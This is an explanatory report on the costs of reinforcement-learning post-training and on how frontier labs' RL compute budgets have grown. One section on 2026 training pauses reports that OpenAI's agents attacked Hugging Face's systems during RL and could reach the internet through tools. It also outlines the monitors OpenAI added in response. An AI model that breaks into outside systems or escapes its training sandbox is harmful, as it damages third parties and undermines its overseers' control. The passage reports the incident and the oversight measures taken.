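# Frontier labs' reinforcement-learning compute budgets, and whether work that can run anywhere is work that small developers can afford

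## What does a developer pay for when it trains a model by reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts in stages during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. A shorter stage of fine-tuning on worked examples usually follows. The model then goes through reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, in which it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests suit this stage well because ordinary software can check the results.

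RL post-training consists largely of generating text, and the machines that do this need not be in one building. Some people infer that frontier-level reasoning is coming within reach of developers without a large cluster. Judging that inference requires knowing what developers spend the money on.

The cost of RL doesn't include pretraining, but RL depends on it. A model with random weights almost never solves a task, so there would be almost nothing to reward. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of chess games, then trained them by RL on chess puzzles. Models with longer pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after the same amount of RL compute. A developer therefore needs a good pretrained model, either its own or one published by someone else.

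### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of tasks, and the model produces several rollouts for each one. A rollout is a complete attempt at the task, including the reasoning and any tool use. The number of rollouts per task varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 64, while *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used 16 for each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 rollouts per step.

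A grader then scores each rollout. For a mathematics problem, the grader may be a few lines of code that return 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. When no such check exists, the developer can use another language model as the grader.

A raw score is a poor guide by itself, since a 1 on a task that the model always solves carries no lesson. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well the first will do. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the second model and compared rollouts of the same task with one another instead, a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If the rollouts of one task receive the scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

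Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over that task's group. Suppose that one rollout out of four solves the task. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The trainer (the machines that compute weight updates) then makes the tokens of the successful rollout more likely and the tokens of the failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers and with a limit on how far one update can push. If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero. The developer has then paid for four rollouts that teach the model nothing.

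Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the generating machines, which use them in the next step. A run can take hundreds or thousands of steps.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out the usual rule of thumb. Passing one token through the model, the forward pass, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Learning from that token also requires a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counted only active parameters. This matters today because many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their weights for any one token. The rule leaves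 out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, so it underestimates compute for very long rollouts.

In RL the model handles its own output at least twice. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter to write each token and 6 to learn from it, 8 in all. Shen and colleagues use the same count and add 2 more if the run also compares the model with a frozen earlier copy. With a total of 8, generation is a quarter of the arithmetic. Its share rises when the trainer throws rollouts away. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of models that act as agents, the trainer dropped every group with equal scores, and generation took 89% of the FLOP. (That figure includes the text that the agents read as well as what they wrote.)

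Developers, however, usually pay by the GPU-hour (one graphics processor for one hour), and generation accounts for more of that bill than its FLOP suggest. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports step times for an RL run on a model with 8 billion parameters. An average step took 185.3 seconds, including 133.6 for generation, 31.4 for the weight update, and 17.9 for passing the finished rollouts through the model again to recompute the probability of each token. By the rule of thumb, this second pass needs about as many FLOP as generating the rollouts, yet it took less than a seventh of the time.

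The cause is mostly memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory. To write one token, a GPU has to read all the active weights. If it is working on b rollouts at once, one reading serves b tokens. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the resulting cost:

GPU-seconds per token = the larger of pN / (bB) and 2N / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip reads per second and C the FLOP it performs per second. As an invented example, suppose a model has 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each and runs on a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Reading the weights takes 6.7 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.02 milliseconds. With a single rollout in progress, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and keeping them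 busy takes about 330 simultaneous rollouts. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost $3.70 with one rollout and about a cent with 330. Finished rollouts do not have this problem, because the GPU can process all their tokens in parallel.

Two things make it hard to keep 330 rollouts going at all times, according to *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the RL system of the Chinese company Meituan. Each rollout in progress needs its own working memory, which grows with the rollout's length and limits how many fit on a chip. Rollouts also vary in length, with the 99th percentile more than ten times the median. Near the end of a step, most machines are idle while a few long rollouts finish, and extra chips do not help much because each token of a rollout depends on the ones before it.

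Hu and colleagues put generation at 50–80% of step time, but the share depends on the length of the rollouts, and generation doesn't always dominate. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the report of a small project that trained Cantonese reasoning models, gives timings for two phases. In the early phase, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one, for which weight updates took 41%. Once the models wrote long chains of reasoning, generation took 81% and 87%.

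### What asynchronous RL changes

In the step described so far, the trainer waits for the last rollout, and the generating machines then wait for the trainer. Asynchronous RL lets rollouts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, so generation and training can run at the same time. A lag of 2 to 5 steps is common, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Hu and colleagues set an explicit bound K, so that the trainer accepts a rollout only if the copy that generated it is at most K versions old. A larger K reduces waiting but makes the data staler.

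Asynchronous RL is now ordinary practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using it for nearly all of that model's RL tasks, but generation and training take turns on the same devices, so asynchronous work does not have to be spread out. Other systems give each stage its own pool of machines. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that this lets developers use different chips for each stage, since generation needs memory bandwidth and weight updates need fast arithmetic. If the pools are separate and training can tolerate a delay, the generating machines can in principle be far from the training machines.

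Asynchronous RL reduces idle time but not the number of tokens a model has to generate. Iso and colleagues also ran an asynchronous test with 12 nodes (groups of GPUs) for generation and 4 for training. A step took 75.0 seconds instead of 185.3, but on 16 nodes instead of 8. If the nodes and batches were alike, machine time per step fell by only about a fifth. *ReFlow* (2026) points out that some idle time remains because the speeds of generation and training still diverge during a run. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) adds that generation need not hold up the whole step even without stale rollouts, since the grader can score finished rollouts while longer ones are still running.

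### The bill as a sum

The full cost of an RL run, its RL bill, is then roughly

RL bill = (rollouts × tokens per rollout × price per token) + grading + environments + weight updates

An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model acts, and the rule for scoring the result. The following calculation is for a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, with 10,000 rollouts per step. All of its numbers are invented.

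| Term | Invented quantity | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 10 million rollouts × 10,000 tokens × $1 per million tokens | $100,000 |
| Grading | simple programs | $10,000 |
| Environments | building and running them | $50,000 |
| Weight updates | GPU-hours on the trainer | $40,000 |
| Total | | $200,000 |

If the price per token halves, the total falls by a quarter, to $150,000. If the developer instead moves to harder tasks, which need rollouts ten times as long, generation costs $1 million at the original price. The cost of weight updates rises to $400,000 because the trainer processes the same tokens. The total is then $1.46 million, even if nothing else changes.

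The synchronous test by Iso and colleagues had a similar result. They used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, so the main model can produce more than one token each time it reads its weights. Generation time fell by about 35%, but the whole step took only 26% less time because the other stages took as long as before.

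The smaller terms in the table can also grow. Rule-based grading took only about 11 seconds over 150 steps in the early phase of *CantoneseLLM v2*, but a grader that is itself a language model needs its own forward passes. Besta and colleagues note that scoring each step of the reasoning may require running such a grader many times per rollout. Environments are partly a labour cost, since Jaghouar and colleagues describe building them as software engineering that needs contributors with expertise in many fields.

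The sum covers only one successful run, but the developer also pays for failed attempts. The main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed attempts took another 775. It makes sense to count these separately where the figures exist.

### Where the work runs, and what it adds up to

Work is dispersible if it can run on machines in many places joined by ordinary network links. It is affordable for a given developer if that developer can pay the total. These are different properties, because spreading work out does not by itself lower the total. If the imaginary developer scatters its generation over a thousand homes, the run still needs 100 billion tokens, and somebody still pays for the chips and the electricity. Scattering changes the total only by changing a price or a quantity. Spare chips might be cheap to rent, for instance, or slow ones might waste so much time that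 they end up more expensive.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI computing, judges that training over the internet at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

Whether a developer can afford the total also depends on its target. The target could be a fixed capability level, such as the performance of today's best model, or the level of whichever model is best at the time, which rises as models improve. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that a developer can spend $1 million, that reaching today's best level costs $8 million, and that better methods and chips halve this cost every year. The developer can afford to reach that level in three years. If the leading labs double their spending each year from $8 million, they will by then be spending $64 million on a better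 model.

The developer in this example has succeeded by the fixed standard, but it succeeds by the moving one only if it can match the result while spending less. Epoch AI expects a milder version of this gap for decentralized projects, with less compute than the frontier but enough gains in efficiency to keep them from falling very far behind.

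## How much compute do frontier labs spend on reinforcement learning, and how fast is it growing?

Real budgets have grown faster than in the invented example above, where the leading labs doubled their spending every year. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. RL seems to take a growing share of it, but the frontier labs publish very little about that share. Most of the public evidence is a remark by one chief executive, two charts with missing scales, a stock-market filing that does not separate RL from other research, and estimates by outside analysts.

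OpenAI and Anthropic, taken as whole companies, are probably spending as much compute on RL as on pretraining in 2026. Google was probably still spending less on RL than on pretraining at the end of 2025. Nobody outside the labs can say with much confidence how the two compare within individual training runs.

### The disclosures of 2025

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending on the RL stage was still "small for all players". He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise that to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. He also put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, at "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. An RL stage of $1 million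 would have been a few per cent of that.

Josh You of Epoch AI discussed the remark in May 2025 and could not tell whether Amodei's figures described a particular model or were just an example. He thought Amodei clearly believed that RL stages at the time cost well below hundreds of millions of dollars, though Amodei was presumably guessing about other companies' models. Hundreds of millions of dollars would have bought more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the cloud prices of the time, about the scale of the largest training runs.

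The few models with published details fit this picture. Erdil had estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were close to those of OpenAI's o1, cost about a fifth as much as the pretraining of its base model. Nvidia reported 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. You assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of what the original base model had taken. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning he multiplied 90 steps by 64 problems, 8 rollouts per problem and perhaps 10,000 tokens per rollout, and got 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter and token, a model with 14 billion parameters then needs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. (The count of 8 FLOP per parameter and token would make it 5 × 10¹⁹, which changes nothing.)

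These last two models are a poor guide to how much RL compute frontier labs use. Before RL, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models had therefore already learned much of what they would otherwise have had to learn through RL. A lab trying to build the world's best model has no stronger model to copy from.

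OpenAI gave the first sign of how fast frontier RL compute was growing. In the livestream introducing o3, the successor to o1, it plotted both models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. On that plot, the finished o3 had used ten times as much compute as the finished o1. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1.

The presenters did not say what kind of compute the horizontal axis measured. You argues that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already scores around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very surprising if that small amount also included pretraining. His argument is convincing, but the chart still shows only that o3's RL stage used ten times as much compute as o1's. The RL stage of o3 could have cost $10 million if o1's cost $1 million, or $100 million if o1's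 cost $10 million, and the chart does not show which is more likely.

xAI went further when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. The company said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, The Information reported. A slide in the livestream also showed the new model's RL compute as equal to its pretraining compute. This slide is the most direct evidence from any lab that the two had become equal, but its vertical axis had no labels. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, warned readers not to treat the plot as precise. He also warned against inferring that RL must be near its limit because it had caught up with pretraining, since the speed of new releases suggested the opposite to him.

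If the slide was accurate and Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining, RL for Grok 3 used about a tenth as much compute as pretraining, which is roughly similar to the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. The slide's missing unit still matters, because generation leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle much of the time, so an RL run that takes as many GPU-hours as pretraining usually performs fewer FLOP. If xAI was counting GPU-hours, RL for Grok 4 cost as much as pretraining but probably performed fewer FLOP.

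### OpenAI and Google after Grok 4

OpenAI's approach to GPT-5 differed from what xAI said it had done. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI could have post-trained a smaller model until the total compute matched GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training is hard to scale quickly. A lab has to test many variants, which takes time and compute, and design and collect a large amount of good training material. OpenAI was short of time because rivals were taking customers, and Anthropic's models had been better at programming.

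In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, nevertheless credit post-training and RL with all of OpenAI's progress in these 18 months. They say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o.

If they are right, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4o once and used the result for several flagship models, so each new round of RL raised the ratio of RL to pretraining compute while pretraining compute stayed the same. RL compute can therefore overtake a model's pretraining compute without reaching that of the largest pretraining runs of its day, such as the one for GPT-4.5.

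The ratio was much lower at Google, where Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro took less than 5% as much compute as pretraining when the model launched in 2025. Google did more post-training for Gemini 3, but they still thought the amount was small compared with other labs'. They put the Chinese developer Qwen at around 5% as well. These are analysts' estimates and could be well off, but the Gemini 2.5 Pro figure would have to be about twenty times too low for post-training compute to have matched pretraining. Google had one of the best models in the world at the time, so a lab could be at the frontier in 2025 with comparatively little RL if its pretraining was very strong.

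Kourabi and Patel also write that the supply of tasks limits growth when chips are available. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch. More than 35 companies now sell environments to the labs. Imitation websites, on which a model can practise ordering food or filling in forms, often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. That comes to between $2 million and $20 million, which is small next to the compute bill, but building them is slow and takes many people.

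### How much compute the labs have in total

A lab runs RL on the same chips as its other work, so its total computing capacity is an upper limit on its RL compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this capacity for five developers at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
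|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because both companies own huge numbers of chips and use many of them for other things. A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity would still have the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s.

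Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest for inference (running finished models for customers).

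Anthropic's computing and related infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in January to June 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the IPO prospectus it filed in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that these costs were four times as high in the second quarter as a year before. The prospectus does not list RL spending separately. Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers.

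The filing does allow a rough upper limit on RL spending. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion in those six months, which leaves about $6.6 billion for everything else. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts a generous allowance for free users and arrives at $5.93 billion or more for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. If RL were a tenth of that, Anthropic would have spent about $600 million on it in half a year, and the estimates in the next part of this section suggest a much larger share.

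OpenAI has committed a larger sum, about $50 billion, to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in July 2026, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, that short-term rental prices had risen by more than 40% since February, and that large labs pay even more because they need security and many chips in one place. He estimates that the labs' compute itself is growing about threefold a year.

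### The shift from pretraining to RL

SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining falls from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. Lambert (2026) showed the chart in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk at Cornell University, and took it from the news site OfficeChai. The later quarters are estimates, so they should carry less weight than the earlier ones.

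In the chart, the share of work other than pretraining and post-training, presumably mostly inference, grows from 28% to 38%. According to Dwarkesh Patel, Epoch AI put inference at about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. At the end of the period, research and training would make up the other 62%, which is between the half that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025 and the 66% or more that Tom's Hardware calculates for Anthropic in early 2026. The chart's split between research and serving customers therefore looks plausible. These comparisons don't test its split between pretraining and RL, for which SemiAnalysis is the only source.

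The chart also leaves Google out. In January 2026, the same firm thought Google was spending much less on post-training than its rivals, so a chart that included Google would probably show a smaller shift.

A share of a company's compute also differs from the size of a training run, because labs use most of their research compute for experiments, trial runs and models they never release. Epoch AI found that final training runs used about 12% of research and development compute at the Chinese company MiniMax, leaving out its video models, and it considers OpenAI's fraction to be similar. If the same fraction held for RL, a company that used 55% of its compute for post-training and RL would use about 7% for the runs behind its released models.

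Even those runs may each consist of several. Lambert says that developers now train several specialist models, each with its own RL, and then train one final model on what the specialists produce. He credits the Chinese company Xiaomi with this method and says that DeepSeek, Nvidia and OpenAI have since used it. If so, the RL compute behind one released model is the total across all its specialists.

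Lambert also says that reinforcement learning uses so much compute because long rollouts take up more memory, many tasks need a language model as grader, and the tasks themselves have become long. He shows data from Microsoft's AI division, which he does not count among the frontier labs, on a million rollouts from one day of a single run. The median rollout took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, 51 minutes for web research and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. He estimates that rollouts of an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens each. A lab that moves from mathematics to software engineering can therefore use far more compute for the same number of rollouts.

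### A smaller share of a larger total

Pretraining's share of compute fell from 67% to 7%, but whether the labs use less compute for it depends on how fast the total grew. Suppose, for illustration, that the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled every year over the 2.75 years of the chart. The total would then grow by a factor of 4^2.75, or about 45. The table sets the total in early 2024 at 100.

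| | Early 2024 | Late 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67 | 320 | about 5-fold |
| Post-training and RL | 5 | 2,500 | about 500-fold |
| Everything else | 28 | 1,700 | about 60-fold |
| Total | 100 | 4,500 | about 45-fold |

Only the percentages come from SemiAnalysis; the fourfold growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has established that it held for both companies or through 2026. If total compute instead grew threefold a year, the total would have risen about 20-fold, pretraining would have doubled, and RL would have grown about 230-fold. Pretraining compute would have shrunk only if the total grew less than about 2.3-fold a year, which is below every estimate mentioned here. So the two companies very likely use more compute for pretraining now than in early 2024, even though its share has fallen.

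Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 point the same way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's pretrained models predict text that they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own program code. The measure is log-perplexity, the average over all tokens of

−ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

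and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 40%. Pachocki writes that the newest models are below 0.8, and that one at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The improvement was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz observes on his blog, thezvi, that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The flat period fits Kourabi and Patel's account, in which OpenAI kept using one base model and improved it through post-training. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that help with the work.

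The figures can't confirm the fivefold growth in the illustration. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the rule that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the scores don't correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the sample of text is small. Log-perplexity measures the quality of pretraining, which can improve through better methods as well as more compute. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that OpenAI has stopped investing in pretraining.

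If the labs are improving both pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), a smaller developer has to find a comparable base model before its RL budget matters.

### Tenfold every few months, then fourfold a year

You's May 2025 article forecast the growth of RL compute, starting from the jump between o1 and o3. If labs kept multiplying RL compute by ten every three to five months, it would soon reach the scale of the largest training runs overall. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which he estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

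DeepSeek-R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest training runs of any kind took a little over 10²⁶, about 170 times as much. Closing that gap takes about 2.2 tenfold increases. At three to five months per tenfold increase, RL would catch up in 7 to 11 months, which is why You expected the two to meet by 2026. He said several things could prevent this, including a shortage of suitable problems, RL failing to work outside mathematics and programming, and the cost of experiments.

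You's forecast has been more accurate about the general direction than the pace. If xAI's slide was accurate, Grok 4 reached the meeting point only two months after the forecast. OpenAI was slower, largely for the reasons You had listed, since GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. Google had hardly begun. SemiAnalysis projects that post-training compute will far exceed pretraining compute at OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but its projection covers whole companies, while You was forecasting the size of training runs.

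As another rough test, the 500-fold growth over 2.75 years in the illustration above averages a little under tenfold a year, whereas tenfold every four months would be a thousandfold a year. The labs may have grown at the faster rate for a short time, possibly from o1 to o3, but they cannot have kept it up for long.

The second half of the forecast, that growth slows after the meeting point, is more secure because it is mostly arithmetic. Post-training and RL could grow 11-fold as a share of compute, from 5% to 55%, but a 55% share cannot double. The labs' RL compute will therefore grow from now on at about the rate of their total compute, unless they find much more efficient ways to use it.

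That rate is still high. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's February 2026 dashboard, cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. You's fourfold rate and the recent increases in Anthropic's costs are close to this, while OpenAI's planned threefold rise in spending for 2026 is somewhat lower.

The labs' growth can't outpace the world's supply of chips forever, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of all AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 and a smaller share the year before, so some of its growth came from taking a larger share of the total. It has room to keep doing this for a few years, but the capacity is expensive. Dwarkesh Patel put the yearly rent for one gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with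 the head of SemiAnalysis. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $19 billion to $25 billion a year.

### The pauses of 2026

Security concerns, rather than money or chips, led OpenAI to hold back its RL in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was on hold. It said it did so because its agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at breaking into computers. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, which it published the following month.

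RL is more exposed to such interruptions than pretraining because the model runs code and uses tools during training, and may find a way onto the internet. After the attack, OpenAI paused all use in its research clusters of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

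Some of the cost is permanent. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring for all RL training with tools on its more capable models. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, and larger models investigate anything that looks suspicious. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. In the previous section's hypothetical run, where rollouts cost $100,000 out of a total of $200,000, monitoring at that rate would add $20,000.

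In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until the labs agree on shared safety standards. Such slowdowns would give smaller developers some time, but the August pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's compute budget for the year was still about $50 billion.

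## What does more reinforcement-learning compute buy?

Frontier labs will keep raising their RL budgets only if the extra compute improves their models enough to justify the cost. If the improvements stopped, smaller developers could catch up by waiting. Published evidence suggests that any one model trained on a fixed set of tasks eventually stops benefiting from more compute. Labs can make further gains by starting from a better model, allowing longer rollouts or adding harder tasks, each of which usually costs more.

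### A curve that flattens

The first large systematic study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), came from a group working mostly at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that were correct.

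Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. So A describes how good the model can get, and B and C_mid describe how quickly it gets there. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems.

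The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and it closely predicted the rest. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. With these values, the formula gives the following shares of the possible gain.

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
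| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | more than 99.9% |

Doubling the run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours therefore added about 5% of the possible gain, or at most 3 percentage points of pass rate. The table also shows that the disadvantage of having a tenth of a rival's budget depends on where the rival is on the curve. When the rival has 100,000 GPU-hours, the poorer developer gets less than half of the possible gain while the rival gets nearly all of it, but the poorer developer is only about 2% behind when the rival has a million.

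A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, would have been badly misleading here. One fitted to the same first half of the run predicts that the model will eventually solve every problem.

It is less clear how far ahead such curves can predict. The main run tested the forecast over a doubling of compute. In a second run, using Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, the researchers predicted the result at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. Labs planning tenfold increases need to forecast much further ahead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar curves and found that their reliability varied with the mixture of training tasks and the subject of the test.

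Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted performance well across a hundredfold increase in compute for agents playing two computer games. They had to measure performance by how often one agent outscored another, because the average score didn't extrapolate well. In one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue against expecting a scaling law for every RL environment. A lab that moves from mathematics to, say, office work can't assume that its old curve applies.

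### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time in a basic recipe. Some changes raised the ceiling a lot. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The generating machines and the trainer run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is sensitive to this mismatch, and the extra precision reduces it. Replacing the loss function (the rule that turns scores into weight changes) also raised the ceiling substantially. Other choices, such as how the trainer averages over rollouts and how it scales the advantages, mostly changed the speed. A more continuous form of asynchronous RL helped mainly by reducing idle time.

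The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Most versions now reached about the same ceiling and differed only in speed. Algorithm details therefore seem to matter most when the rest of the recipe is poor. This agrees with the survey *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), which lists loss design among the choices that affect speed, and training data, grader quality, context length and architecture among those that can raise the ceiling.

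Three changes to the scale of the run raised the ceiling even with the good recipe.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same, with batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that differed by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The differences from the first row are all larger than 0.02.

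Longer rollouts and larger batches raise the performance a model can eventually reach, but they take more than four times as many GPU-hours to achieve half of the possible gain. After 2,542 GPU-hours, the standard run has achieved half of its possible gain, while the large-batch run has achieved about 8% of its own. A developer that copied the large-batch setting on a small budget would probably end up with a worse model.

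Scout, the larger model, overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. That figure leaves out Scout's extra pretraining, but a developer who downloads the model doesn't pay for it.

### Ten thousand times the training, or a hundred times the thinking

A lab can also improve a reasoning model's answers by letting it generate more tokens before it replies, which researchers call inference scaling. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared this with scaling RL and concluded that adding compute to RL training improves answers much less.

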